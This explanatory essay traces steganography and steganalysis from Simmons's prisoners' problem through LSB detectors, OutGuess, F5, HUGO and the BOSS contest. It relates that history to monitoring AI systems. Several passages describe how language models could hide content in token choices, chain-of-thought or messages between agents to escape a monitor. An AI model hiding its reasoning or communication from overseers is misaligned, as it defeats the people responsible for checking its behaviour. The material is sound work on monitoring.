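# What the history of steganalysis teaches about monitoring hidden communication by AI systems

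## Hidden messages, the monitors who look for them, and how detection is scored

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking data, such as a photograph, a sound file or a paragraph of text, so that only the intended reader notices it. It differs from encryption, which makes a message unreadable but does not hide that someone is sending secrets. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect whether data carries a hidden message, even if nobody can read the message. Steganography is an ancient practice, and Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, recall Herodotus's story of a warning about Xerxes that reached the Greeks hidden under the wax of a writing tablet.

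Researchers call an item with no hidden message a *cover*, the same item with a message hidden in it a *stego object*, and the message itself the *payload*, which they measure in bits. For more than 25 years, designers of hiding methods and designers of detectors have developed new techniques in response to each other's work, first for digital photographs and later for text, often in contests with published scores.

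That record is now also relevant to AI developers, who oversee their models in part by reading what they write. A model that could hide content in its text would escape this oversight. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) see early signs that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do this, and find that there are no general methods for detecting it. How much the earlier record helps depends on who is hiding the message, who is meant to read it, and what the monitor knows.

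### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, imagined two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and delivers it only if it looks harmless. If he finds or even suspects a coded message, he puts them in solitary confinement. Their letters must therefore carry the plan and still look ordinary. Their one advantage over the warden is a secret key that they agreed on before they were locked up, which determines, for instance, where in a letter the bits are hidden.

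*Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (Böhme, 2010) describes the digital version. The sender runs a program that takes a cover, a payload and a key, and returns a stego object. The recipient runs a second program with the same key to recover the payload from the stego object, without needing the original cover. The monitor, which the literature still usually calls the "warden", sees only what travels between them.

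According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story to get academics to think about a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might smuggle forbidden data past its monitors. Simmons found that the codes used to prove a message genuine could carry such data. In the story, the prisoners insist on these codes because the warden might forge letters. They can turn some of the authentication bits into a hidden channel, which weakens their protection against forgery but leaves the open part of the message unchanged. Simmons wrote in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that, under reasonable conditions, the prisoners could make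 this channel as hard to notice as the underlying cryptographic algorithm is to break. The field therefore began with a case in which inspection was unlikely to succeed.

A passive monitor only inspects messages, while an active one may also alter them in transit. Postal censors of the twentieth century were often active. Anderson and Petitcolas describe one who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a rough count of publications that over 90% of current steganography research concerns a sender who modifies an existing cover and a monitor who is passive. A language model mostly writes new text and has no original to modify, so most of this research addresses a somewhat different problem.

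### What the monitor knows

Research on detection usually assumes that the monitor knows the hiding method in full but not the key. The convention comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that the security of a cipher must lie in the choice of key, and that a prudent designer assumes the opponent knows everything else. In steganography, this means that the monitor may have a copy of the hiding program and use it to make and study any number of stego objects. A method that still escapes detection deserves some trust, because it does not rely on a secret program that could leak.

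The principle does not apply to hidden messages as directly as it does to ciphers. Böhme points out that a hider also chooses the cover, a choice with no direct counterpart in cryptography. Researchers must make a separate assumption about whether the monitor knows what kind of covers the hider uses, and a detector's score can depend heavily on that assumption.

Kerckhoffs's principle favors the monitor by assuming that the monitor knows the hiding method. Researchers who built high-scoring detectors for images usually had a copy of the hiding program. A developer monitoring an AI model has no such copy if the model learned its own way of hiding messages during training, and so works under worse conditions than those in which the published scores were obtained.

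### Invisible to the eye, visible to a test

A greyscale photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as an eight-bit number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The lowest bit determines only whether the number is even or odd. The simplest hiding method overwrites the lowest bits with payload bits, which changes each pixel's value by at most 1. This method can use one bit in every eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels can hide about 32 kilobytes, or some 5,000 words of plain text.

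Nobody looking at the picture would notice the message, but Anderson and Petitcolas judged such messages trivial to detect for anyone alert enough to check. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another in regular ways, and changes too small to see can disturb those regularities. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a more careful method hides 0.4 bits per pixel by changing 7.65% of the pixels, and the altered image looks the same as the original. At payloads above roughly 0.4 bits per pixel, however, the best current detectors have an average error below 10% against most existing hiding methods on the standard test images.

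*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives an extreme case. Suppose every cover is a random string of bits with an even number of ones. The sender writes one encrypted payload bit over the first bit, then sets the last bit so that the number of ones is odd. At most two bits change, even in a string of a million, and nobody without the key can read the payload. Yet a monitor who counts the ones catches every message and never accuses an innocent sender.

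Most photographs circulate as JPEG files. JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients instead of storing each pixel. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern of light and dark. The compression then rounds the coefficients, which turns many of them into zeros and makes the file small. The quality factor, a setting that runs up to 100, controls the rounding, with a higher factor giving finer steps and a larger file. Hiding methods for JPEG typically change the rounded coefficients by one. Researchers often state the payload in bits per nonzero coefficient, not counting the coefficient that records a block's average brightness.

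### False alarms and missed detections

A detector can err by flagging an innocent cover or by missing a stego object. The false alarm rate, α, is the share of covers it flags, and the missed detection rate, β, is the share of stego objects it misses. Most detectors first compute a number, such as an estimate of the hidden message's length, and raise an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases missed detections.

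Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hidden messages but also flags more innocent images. In an example from Westfeld, a steganalysis researcher in Dresden, the detector estimates message length as a share of the maximum. Its readings average 0 on innocent images and 0.1 on images with messages a tenth of the maximum length. Both sets of readings follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.0608 on the innocent images. A threshold of 0.1 catches half of the images with messages and flags 5% of the innocent ones. If the readings on images with messages scatter just as widely, a threshold of 0.05 would catch about 79% of them and flag about 21% of the innocent images.

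Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a 45-degree line, since a guesser flags covers and stego objects at the same rate. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where the false alarm rate is low. Two detectors' curves can cross, as Böhme notes, and then neither detector is better at every false alarm rate.

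This makes it awkward to rank detectors by a single number, though the practice is common. Image researchers most often report the average error, (α + β)/2, which is 50% for guessing and zero for a perfect detector. Westfeld's detector has an average error of 27.5% at a threshold of 0.1 and about 21% at 0.05, so the lower threshold is better by this measure. A monitor who must follow up every alarm by hand may well prefer the higher threshold, because the lower one quadruples the false alarms, and most alarms are false anyway when hidden messages are rare. Other scores fix one error rate in advance and report the other, such as the missed detection rate at 5% false alarms or the false alarm rate at the threshold where the detector finds half of the stego objects.

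### A limit on every detector

All of these scores describe particular detectors, and a poor score may only mean that nobody has yet built a better one. Cachin found a limit that applies to every possible detector. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $P_C(x)$ be the probability that an innocent sender sends the object $x$, and $P_S(x)$ the probability that a hiding sender does. Then

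$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

This quantity is the average, over the objects that innocent senders produce, of the logarithm of the ratio of each object's two probabilities. It is measured in bits and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if some cover could never occur as a stego object, as in the example with the even and odd strings. For comparison, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads about 56% of the time are 0.01 bits apart.

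A detector, however clever, turns each object into one of two verdicts, and no processing of data can increase the divergence between two distributions. The verdicts on covers and the verdicts on stego objects can therefore be no further apart than the objects themselves were. Written out for the two error rates, this becomes

$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P_C \,\|\, P_S)$$

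If the monitor tolerates no false alarms, α is zero and the inequality becomes $\beta \ge 2^{-D}$. At a divergence of 0.01 bits, $2^{-0.01}$ is 0.993, so every detector misses at least 99.3% of the stego objects. If the monitor tolerates false alarms on 5% of covers, the same inequality caps the detection rate at about 8%, only slightly above the 5% that random flagging would give. These figures apply to a single object. If a sender hides something in each of many independent objects, the divergence adds up and the monitor's chances of detecting it improve.

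Cachin also warned that the mathematics is only as good as its description of what innocent senders send. If covers were strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among them, because it looks like random bits too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For photographs, a monitor can at least collect innocent examples. Anwar and colleagues argue that for the reasoning of language models even this is circular, since anyone collecting a sample of innocent reasoning must already be able to tell which reasoning is innocent. Normal reasoning also differs considerably from one model to the next. Cachin's limit holds even if nobody can write the distributions down, but without them the monitor has no way to build the best detector or to find out how far a given detector falls short of it.

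### Where an AI system can carry hidden content

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each possible next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. After "the weather today is", the words "cold", "sunny" and "lovely" may all be likely, and the choice among them can carry payload much as the lowest bit of a pixel can. A sender who runs the model has the exact probabilities, and so knows the covers far better than a sender who hides messages in photographs. Some methods use this knowledge to reduce the divergence to zero.

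Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) describes monitoring this text as a foundational safety technique for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions.

Hidden content can be placed in what a model reads, such as a prompt, an image, a web page or training data. The sender is then typically a person, and the model decodes the content. The two have usually had no chance to agree on a key, so the content must work on the model as it is. The monitor can therefore test the content on a second copy of the model, which should also react to it. Simmons's warden could not do this. A sender who can tamper with the training data has an advantage, because training can teach the model a secret trigger that serves as a key.

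The intended reader of what a model writes may be a person, another model or the model itself. Anwar and colleagues distinguish messages to other models from reasoning that a monitor cannot understand but that remains useful to the model that wrote it. Karpov tests for such reasoning by asking models to answer a harmless question while solving a different problem in the same text, for example by letting the first letters of sentences spell out intermediate results. The model is then both sender and recipient, so it does not have to share a key. A monitor may be unable to decode a message even when there is no key, because Anwar and colleagues also name prior knowledge and computing resources as things that can determine who is able to decode it.

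Messages between agents most closely resemble the prison, since two parties communicate over an open channel that a monitor reads. The agents may have received a key in their instructions, or they may be copies of one model and share whatever it learned in training. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that parties with no shared secret can also hide messages, because the sender needs only the recipient's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the recipient can decrypt. The sender encrypts the payload and stores each resulting bit by making the number of ones in a small block of the cover odd or even. The monitor can read these odd and even values too, but innocent covers also yield values that look random, and only the recipient can decrypt the hidden message. This method works against a passive monitor, but an active one who may change a single bit per block can set every value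 to even and erase the message.

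## The first detectors: least-significant-bit hiding, 1999 to 2005

Least-significant-bit replacement overwrites the lowest bit of each pixel. Its flaw is that the direction of each change depends on the pixel's original value, even though each change is small. An even value can only stay the same or rise by one, and an odd value can only stay the same or fall by one. For example, 100 can become 101 but never 99, and 101 can become 100 but never 102. The 256 grey values therefore form 128 pairs, each an even number 2k and the odd number 2k+1, and hiding a message moves pixels only within their pair.

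Suppose a photograph has 900 pixels of value 100 and 500 of value 101. The bits of an encrypted payload look like coin tosses. If the sender writes one payload bit into every pixel, about half of the 900 become 101 and about half of the 500 become 100, which leaves roughly 700 of each. If the sender uses only half of the pixels, the counts move halfway, to about 800 and 600. The total stays at 1,400 in every case.

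### The chi-square test

Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann presented a test for this evening-out at a 1999 workshop and published it as *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (2000). The monitor can run the test without the original photograph because hiding a message does not change the sum of the two counts in a pair. Whatever the original counts were, a full-length message would bring both close to their average, here 700. For each pair, the monitor squares the gap between the even value's count and this average, then divides by the average. The untouched photograph gives 200²/700, or about 57. After hiding, the even value's count might be 712, which gives about 0.2.

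The monitor adds up these numbers over all pairs and uses the chi-square distribution to turn the total into a probability, p, which is the chance of a mismatch at least that large if the lowest bits were random. Unlike in most statistical tests, a large p is the suspicious result, because the pairs in an ordinary photograph rarely match. JSteg, the first publicly available program for hiding messages in JPEG files, filled the usable places in order from the start of the image. If the monitor tests longer and longer stretches from the start of such a file, p stays high until the message ends and then drops sharply, which also reveals the message's length.

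A sender can avoid this by using the key to scatter the payload over the whole image, so that untouched pixels keep the pairs uneven. Westfeld (2003), in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, measured how quickly the test fails as the sender uses fewer places. On a colour photograph, p was 100% when a program had overwritten every lowest bit, 68.8% when it had used 95% of the places, and 1.85% at 94%. Westfeld made the test more sensitive by combining each pixel's red, green and blue values into one number, which contains one payload bit on average even if the sender uses only a third of the places. With the most sensitive way of combining them, p was 90.6% at a third of capacity and 37.7% at a tenth, compared with 2.5% for the clean picture.

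### RS analysis

Most hiding programs on the internet scattered their bits this way, according to DDE's *Methods Description*, a page from Jessica Fridrich's laboratory at Binghamton. The laboratory developed RS analysis to detect this kind of hiding. The lowest bits of a photograph look random when viewed alone, but they are related to the higher bits. In *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001) used this relationship for detection, measuring it through the smoothness of small groups of pixels.

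Four neighbouring pixels with the values 50, 50, 51 and 51 have a roughness of 1, which is the sum of the differences between neighbours. The monitor alters the middle two pixels in one of two ways. Ordinary flipping makes the same swaps as hiding, such as 50 with 51 and 100 with 101, and gives 50, 51, 50, 51, with a roughness of 3. Shifted flipping swaps values across those pairs, such as 49 with 50 and 51 with 52, and gives 50, 49, 52, 51, with a roughness of 5. A group that becomes rougher is called "regular" and one that becomes smoother is called "singular", hence the name RS.

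In a photograph with no hidden message, both kinds of flipping add a little noise, so regular groups outnumber singular ones by about the same margin under each. A hidden message makes the two margins differ. If hiding has changed a pixel from 100 to 101, ordinary flipping restores it to 100, while shifted flipping moves it to 102, two steps from its original value. As the message grows, the margin under shifted flipping widens and the margin under ordinary flipping shrinks, reaching zero when every pixel carries a message bit.

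The gap between the two margins yields the message's length. Let p now stand for the share of pixels that carry payload. Half of them already had the right lowest bit, so hiding has changed a share of p/2. The monitor measures the margin in the suspect image under ordinary flipping, $d_0$, and under shifted flipping, $d_{-0}$. Then the monitor inverts every lowest bit in the image, which turns the changed share into 1 − p/2, and measures both margins again as $d_1$ and $d_{-1}$. Experiments by Fridrich and colleagues showed that, as the changed share grows, the counts under shifted flipping follow straight lines and those under ordinary flipping follow parabolas. With two further assumptions, that the two kinds of flipping agree on a clean image and that the ordinary margin is zero when half the bits have changed, the curves are fixed and

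$$2(d_1+d_0)x^2+(d_{-0}-d_{-1}-d_1-3d_0)x+d_0-d_{-0}=0,\qquad p=\frac{x}{x-\tfrac12}$$

where x is the solution closer to zero. On a clean image $d_0$ equals $d_{-0}$, so x is zero and the estimated length is zero too.

The estimates were close to the true values. In one colour photograph, three different programs had each used 5% of the capacity, which changed about 2.5% of the lowest bits. RS analysis gave estimates between 2.41% and 2.85%, depending on the program and the colour. The result was worse for a scanned photograph, which gave a reading of about 2.5% before anything was hidden in it. Across 331 clean greyscale JPEG images, the readings had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels, and this variation limits how short a message the method can detect. Fridrich and colleagues estimated that in high-quality images a payload below 0.005 bits per pixel would escape detection. In a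 picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 164 bytes, or roughly two lines of text, compared with the 32 kilobytes that simple overwriting had seemed to offer.

### Changing values by plus or minus one

A small change to the hiding program removes the asymmetry. If a pixel's lowest bit already matches the payload bit, the program leaves the pixel alone. Otherwise it adds or subtracts one at random, whereas replacement allows only one of the two. The recipient reads the lowest bits as before. This method, called LSB matching, changes as many pixels as replacement does and by the same amount, but 100 can now become 99 as well as 101, so values no longer form closed pairs. Ker (2005) reported in *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* that detectors that exploit the asymmetry are "completely ineffective" against it.

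The size of the monitor's loss can be calculated with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observed value if the sender is hiding something, divided by its probability if the sender is innocent. For a monitor who knows both probabilities and can treat pixels as independent, adding up the logarithms of these ratios over all pixels gives the best possible test. Suppose the monitor predicts each pixel's value from its neighbours as μ, the errors of prediction in innocent images follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and hiding changes a small share β of the pixels. If σ is well above 1, the logarithm of the ratio for a pixel of value x is approximately

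$$\text{replacement:}\quad \frac{\beta\,(x-\bar{x})(x-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad \text{plus or minus one:}\quad \frac{\beta}{2\sigma^2}\left[\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right]$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the other member of x's pair, so $x-\bar{x}$ is +1 for odd values and −1 for even ones. The first expression describes a pattern that photographs without hidden messages are unlikely to show. After replacement, odd pixels are on average slightly above their predicted values, and even pixels slightly below. Natural noise doesn't depend on whether a pixel's value is odd or even, so it averages out over many pixels.

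Plus-or-minus-one hiding can be detected only from the squared error, because it makes the picture slightly noisier. If the errors have a standard deviation σ of 5 and every pixel carries a payload bit, their variance rises from 25 to 25.5. A monitor who misjudges the photograph's natural noise variance by 2% cannot tell the difference. For small payloads, even a monitor who knows the noise exactly gets only 1/(2σ²) as much evidence from each pixel as with least-significant-bit replacement. At σ = 5, the monitor needs about 50 times as many pixels to reach the same confidence.

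Hide, an early program of the plus-or-minus-one type, resisted the chi-square test, but Westfeld detected its use in colour images by counting "neighbour colours". Two colours are neighbours if they differ by at most one in each of red, green and blue, so every colour away from the ends of the scale has 26 neighbours. Hiding a message changes pixels of a single colour into various neighbours, many of which would be rare in the original image. The test did barely better than guessing when Ker adapted it to greyscale images, which have only 256 possible values, most of them already in use.

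Ker built the first reliable detectors for greyscale images, using the way hiding blurs the histogram, the table of how often each value occurs. With a payload bit in every pixel, each count becomes about half of its old value plus a quarter of each neighbouring count, which smooths out sharp peaks. Jeremiah Harmsen had already measured this smoothing in colour images. The histograms of greyscale photographs differed in smoothness far more than hiding changed any of them, so Ker compared each image with a half-size copy of itself. Averaging four pixels into one evens out much of the added noise, so the copy gives a rough idea of how smooth the histogram was before hiding. Detection became extremely reliable for full-length messages in JPEG-compressed photographs. For shorter messages, the half-size copy brought no substantial benefit and in one case made detection somewhat worse, but a second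 technique, which counted pairs of adjacent values, still helped.

### OutGuess repairs the histogram

The chi-square test also worked against programs that hid data in JPEG files, because overwriting the lowest bits of the rounded coefficients evens out the coefficients' counts in the same way. Niels Provos first designed his program, OutGuess, to scatter the payload. *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis* (Provos, 2001) then showed that an extended chi-square test, which slides a fixed-size window across the image, could still detect the scattered changes in some parts of it.

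Provos's next version of OutGuess uses at most half of the available coefficients for the payload and keeps the rest for corrections. Whenever hiding turns a coefficient from 2k into 2k+1, the program looks for an unused coefficient of value 2k+1 and turns it into 2k. If it can make every such correction, the histogram is identical to the original's, and no test based only on these counts can find a difference. Provos tried it on 54 photographs from a digital camera, which had an average of 46,000 usable coefficients. He hid the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, about 14,700 bits after compression, and the extended test no longer detected the message.

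An earlier attempt at repair left the histogram more distorted than no repair at all. It balanced each change from zero to one in the lowest bits with a nearby change from one to zero, which preserved the overall share of ones but ignored the coefficients' values. The successful version also had to make extra changes, and Provos warned that these might disturb statistics that nobody had yet thought of.

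In 2002 Fridrich, Goljan and Dorin Hogea found such a statistic at the boundaries between the 8-by-8 blocks of a JPEG image. Changing coefficients increases the jumps in brightness between adjacent blocks, and the sum of these jumps, called blockiness, grows with the number of changes. Repairs increase blockiness too, so an image with repairs should be easier to detect by this measure than one with the same payload and no repairs.

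The monitor uses OutGuess to hide another full-length message in the suspect image. Blockiness rises more slowly if the image already held a message than if it was clean, because some of the new changes undo old ones. To estimate how steep the rise would have been in the original image, the monitor decompresses the suspect image, crops it by four pixels to shift the block grid, and compresses it again. The result resembles the original. In a test on 70 images, 24 of them with hidden messages, the error in the estimated message length averaged −0.48%, with a spread of 6%.

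### F5 and the calibration attack

Westfeld, who had helped to break the first generation of programs, published his own, F5, in 2001. When F5 needs to change a JPEG coefficient, it moves the value one step closer to zero instead of overwriting the lowest bit, so 3 becomes 2 and −3 becomes −2. This creates no closed pairs, so the chi-square test does not detect it. F5 also uses an error-correcting code to make fewer changes. For example, it can store three payload bits in seven coefficients by changing at most one. This averages about 3.4 bits per change, compared with two for simple overwriting.

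Moving coefficients towards zero leaves its own trace. Suppose an image has 5,000 coefficients equal to zero, 2,000 of size one and 1,000 of size two, and F5 changes a tenth of the nonzero coefficients. Then 200 ones become zeros and 100 twos become ones, leaving 5,200 zeros and 1,900 ones. Another photograph could have these counts naturally, so the monitor can't tell that F5 was used unless it knows the photograph's original counts.

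Fridrich, Goljan and Hogea (2003), in *Steganalysis of JPEG Images*, obtained that knowledge with the same cropping step that had worked against OutGuess. Cropping shifts the block grid by four pixels, so the changes no longer line up with the blocks, and the recompressed copy has roughly the same coefficient counts as the original. An analyst can then estimate the share of coefficients F5 has changed from how many more zeros and fewer ones the suspect image has than this copy. Researchers call this technique calibration, and Ker's half-size copies are an independent version of it.

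The attack was less dependable than the first results suggested. Those results came from only 20 images. A later trial with 500 clean images and 500 with messages produced a fairly high rate of false alarms relative to the number of messages it found. Many photographs are already JPEG files when F5 compresses them again, and traces of the first compression can distort the estimate, so the monitor also has to work out the earlier quality factor.

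Each of these hiding programs protected the statistic that the last detector had used but disturbed another one. OutGuess kept the histogram and roughened the block edges, while F5 broke up the pairs and produced too many zeros. A detector built around one flaw, however precise, was useless once a new program removed that flaw. Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid tried to depend less on any single flaw by computing 72 statistics for every image and training a classifier on 1,800 clean images and 1,800 with messages. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 95.6% of OutGuess images with the largest payloads they tried, but only 21.4% of those with the smallest. Detector designers no longer had to work out which statistic a program disturbed, but they needed examples of its output to train on.

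## HUGO and the BOSS contest: hiding where images are hard to predict

Once detectors combined dozens of statistics, a hiding program gained little from repairing one of them, as OutGuess had done with the histogram. Designers instead began choosing where in the picture to make changes. In a clear sky, a pixel has almost the same value as its neighbours, so a monitor can predict it closely, and even a change of one grey level may stand out. In gravel or foliage, neighbouring pixels differ by tens of grey levels, and a change of one is hard to distinguish from this variation. Adaptive embedding concentrates the changes in the gravel and foliage and avoids the sky.

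### A cost for every pixel

An adaptive program first assigns each pixel a cost, which should be high where a change would be easy to detect. The rule that sets the costs is the distortion function. The total distortion of an image is usually the sum of the costs of the pixels the program changes. The program then looks for the way to hide the message with the lowest total distortion. Good codes for this search already exist, so researchers compete mainly on how to set the costs, as *A New Parallel Message-Distribution Technique for Cost-Based Steganography* (2017) explains.

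For a given payload, the lowest average distortion results if the program changes a pixel of cost c with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{-\lambda c}}{1+e^{-\lambda c}}$$

where λ is a single number for the whole image, set by the length of the payload. The formula follows from a balance between information and cost. If the program raises a pixel's probability of change slightly, the pixel can carry more information, in proportion to ln((1−p)/p), and the expected distortion rises in proportion to c. If one pixel offered more information per unit of cost than another, the sender could do better by shifting changes towards it. At the optimum the ratio is therefore the same everywhere, so ln((1−p)/p) = λc, and solving for p gives the formula. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, identifies it as a case of the Gibbs distribution from statistical physics.

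In an example with four pixels and λ set to 1, two pixels are in a smooth area and have a cost of 5 each, and two are in a textured area and have a cost of 1 each. The program changes each smooth pixel with a probability of 0.7% and each textured one with a probability of 26.9%. A smooth pixel then carries about 0.06 bits and a textured one about 0.84 bits, so the four pixels together carry about 1.8 bits, nearly all of them in the textured pair.

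A sender who spread the same 1.8 bits evenly would make fewer changes, 0.38 on average instead of 0.55. But the average distortion would be 1.13 instead of 0.60, because half of the changes would fall on smooth pixels. F5 was designed to make as few changes as possible, whereas an adaptive program makes more changes but puts them where they add less distortion.

If λ is zero, costs have no effect. The program changes each pixel with probability one half, and the four pixels carry four bits, the most they can hold. If the payload is only one bit, λ rises to about 2.1, and the program changes a textured pixel 11% of the time and a smooth one about three times in 100,000.

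These probabilities describe an ideal sender. A real program must also make the pixels encode a particular message that the recipient can read without knowing the original image or the costs. Syndrome-trellis codes, which Filler developed with Jan Judas and Jessica Fridrich, solve this problem. Each message bit depends on whether the lowest bits of a group of pixels add up to an odd or even number. The recipient only needs to know which pixels belong to each group. If a sum has the wrong parity, the sender can correct it by changing any one pixel in the group, preferably a textured one.

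The groups overlap, so a single change can affect several message bits, and a vast number of sets of changes would produce the same message. The code finds the set that causes the least distortion. It works through the image pixel by pixel and keeps only the least distorting sequence of changes that leads to each of a limited number of intermediate states, 1,024 in a typical setting. Computing time therefore grows in proportion to image size, and the distortion comes close to the theoretical minimum.

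### HUGO takes its costs from a detector

HUGO, short for "Highly Undetectable steGO", was the best-known early program of this kind. Filler, Tomáš Pevný and Patrick Bas developed it and published it in 2010 in *Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography*. It scored each possible pixel change by how much the change would disturb the statistics that detectors of the time relied on.

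The leading detector of plus-or-minus-one hiding used 686 statistics, known as SPAM features. For every four pixels in a row, it took the three differences between neighbours and recorded how often each combination of differences occurred. Differences beyond 3 in either direction counted as 3 or −3, which left seven possible values for each difference and 343 combinations. The detector kept one set of 343 for horizontal and vertical rows and another for diagonals. HUGO counts the same kind of combination but allows differences up to 90 in either direction, which gives 181³, or about 5.9 million, combinations in each of its two sets.

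A pixel's cost depends on how far changing that pixel alone by one would shift these counts. Shifts in combinations of small differences, which are common in photographs, weigh much more than shifts in the rare combinations of large differences, so changes in smooth areas have a high cost.

A detector could not easily use so large a model, because it would have to learn the normal range of nearly 12 million counts from a few thousand training images. The sender doesn't need to learn this range, because the program only measures how far each change moves the counts from those of the original image, which it already has. On a standard collection of photographs, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security. But that comparison relied on the detectors of 2010, and HUGO's designers had built it with those detectors in mind.

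### The contest

Bas, Filler and Pevný then invited other researchers to detect HUGO. Their contest, called BOSS for "Break Our Steganographic System", was the first public challenge in steganalysis and ran from September 2010 to January 2011. Participants received 1,000 greyscale test images and had to sort them into covers and stego objects. About half carried a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 13 kilobytes in a 512 by 512 pixel image. The organisers also published HUGO's code and a large collection of photographs without messages, so participants could produce as many training examples as they liked.

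Fridrich, Jan Kodovský, Vojtěch Holub and Miroslav Goljan of Binghamton University won by classifying 80.3% of the images correctly. Gül and Kurugollu came second with 76.8%, and the third-placed entry reached 67%. Random guessing on 1,000 images would score about 50%, give or take one or two points, so all three had clearly found traces of HUGO. After four months of work on one known program, the winners still misjudged about one image in five.

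The conditions favoured them in other ways too. The messages were long, and they knew the length. HUGO also hid the same amount of data in every test image, however smooth. Filler compared this kind of sender with one who fixes the distortion and lets the payload vary, so that textured images carry more. In Filler's tests, which used hiding methods similar to HUGO, the sender who fixed the distortion was harder to detect up to a certain average payload and easier to detect above it.

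By accident, 153 of the contest's 1,000 test images came from a camera that had supplied none of the training photographs. The winning detector wrongly flagged almost 47% of the innocent images from this camera. It had learned the difference between covers and stego objects from other cameras, and that difference did not hold for this one. Researchers call such a loss of accuracy cover-source mismatch, and they later measured it in much larger collections.

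### What the winning attack needed

The winners described their work in two papers. *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) recounts it in chronological order, including the dead ends and false hopes that technical papers usually omit. HUGO kept the differences between neighbouring pixels close to those of the original image, so a detector that counted only those differences had little evidence of a hidden message. The team needed statistics that HUGO's model did not cover.

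They obtained them from noise residuals, which are the differences between each pixel's actual value and a prediction of that value from its neighbours. If three pixels in a row have the values 100, 103 and 104, the average of the outer two predicts 102 for the middle one, and the residual is 1. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the picture's content and leaves mainly noise. A hidden change of one is much larger relative to this noise than to the original brightness values.

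The detector then counts how often residuals of different sizes occur side by side. In the version that later became standard, it rounds each residual to one of five values, from −2 to 2. It then counts how often each of the 5⁴, or 625, possible sequences of four neighbouring residuals occurs, merging sequences that are mirror images of each other. Researchers call these numbers co-occurrence counts. With the three-pixel prediction above, a sequence of four residuals involves six pixels in a row, two more than any combination in HUGO's model.

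No single way of predicting a pixel works for all parts of a photograph. A prediction from the left and right neighbours works along a horizontal edge but fails across a vertical one, and a prediction from a larger square of pixels suits gently curved surfaces. A rich model therefore collects the co-occurrence counts for many different predictions. The contest called for models of 30,000 features or more. *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain* (Holub, Fridrich and Denemark, 2014) uses a later standard version for its tests, with 34,671 features from 39 sub-models, each with three degrees of rounding. Most of these features are almost useless for detection on their own.

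The growth was a deliberate response to HUGO. In January 2011, days after the contest ended, *Steganalysis in high dimensions* (Kodovský and Fridrich, 2011) compared HUGO's ten million dimensions with the 686 and 1,234 features of recent detectors, and argued that steganalysis, like steganography, had to capture more and more statistics.

The support vector machine, the usual learning method of the time, became very slow to train on so many features and large numbers of images. During the contest, the Binghamton team developed an alternative that combines many simple classifiers, each trained on a random selection of the features and a random sample of the training images. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, with the weights chosen to separate covers from stego objects as well as possible, and compares the sum with a threshold. The final decision is by majority vote.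 The team could test each classifier on the training images left out of its sample, so they needed no separate set of images to compare groups of features.

Chaumont and Kouider (2012) write in *Steganalysis by Ensemble Classifiers* that this ensemble performs as well as support vector machines and needs little computing time or memory. According to a description of the method from Binghamton University, training takes so little computation that researchers can use both rich models and larger training sets, and reliable detection of modern hiding methods seems to require both. Gül and Kurugollu had instead handled the large number of features by automatically selecting the useful ones.

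*Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* found that a single linear classifier performed as well as the ensemble, as long as the training procedure kept its weights from fitting accidents of the training images. Researchers had long assumed that the voting itself also helped, by allowing the ensemble to draw a more complicated boundary between covers and stego objects than one weighted sum can. The progress since Lyu and Farid's 72 statistics therefore seems to have come mainly from using better features and far more of them, and from a way to train on them in reasonable time. Rich models remained the standard until they were replaced by neural networks, which, according to Yousfi, clearly outperform them.

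### Fitting a hiding method to one detector

Filler's experiments gave an early sign that security against one set of features could be misleading. Filler tested several adaptive methods, related to HUGO, against a classifier that used the SPAM features. On one collection of photographs, the classifier did no better than guessing at payloads below 0.15 bits per pixel. On noisier scans of analogue photographs, it did no better than guessing up to at least 0.45 bits per pixel. Filler inferred that the changes had probably fallen on pixels that the SPAM features did not cover, so a classifier using other features might still have detected them.

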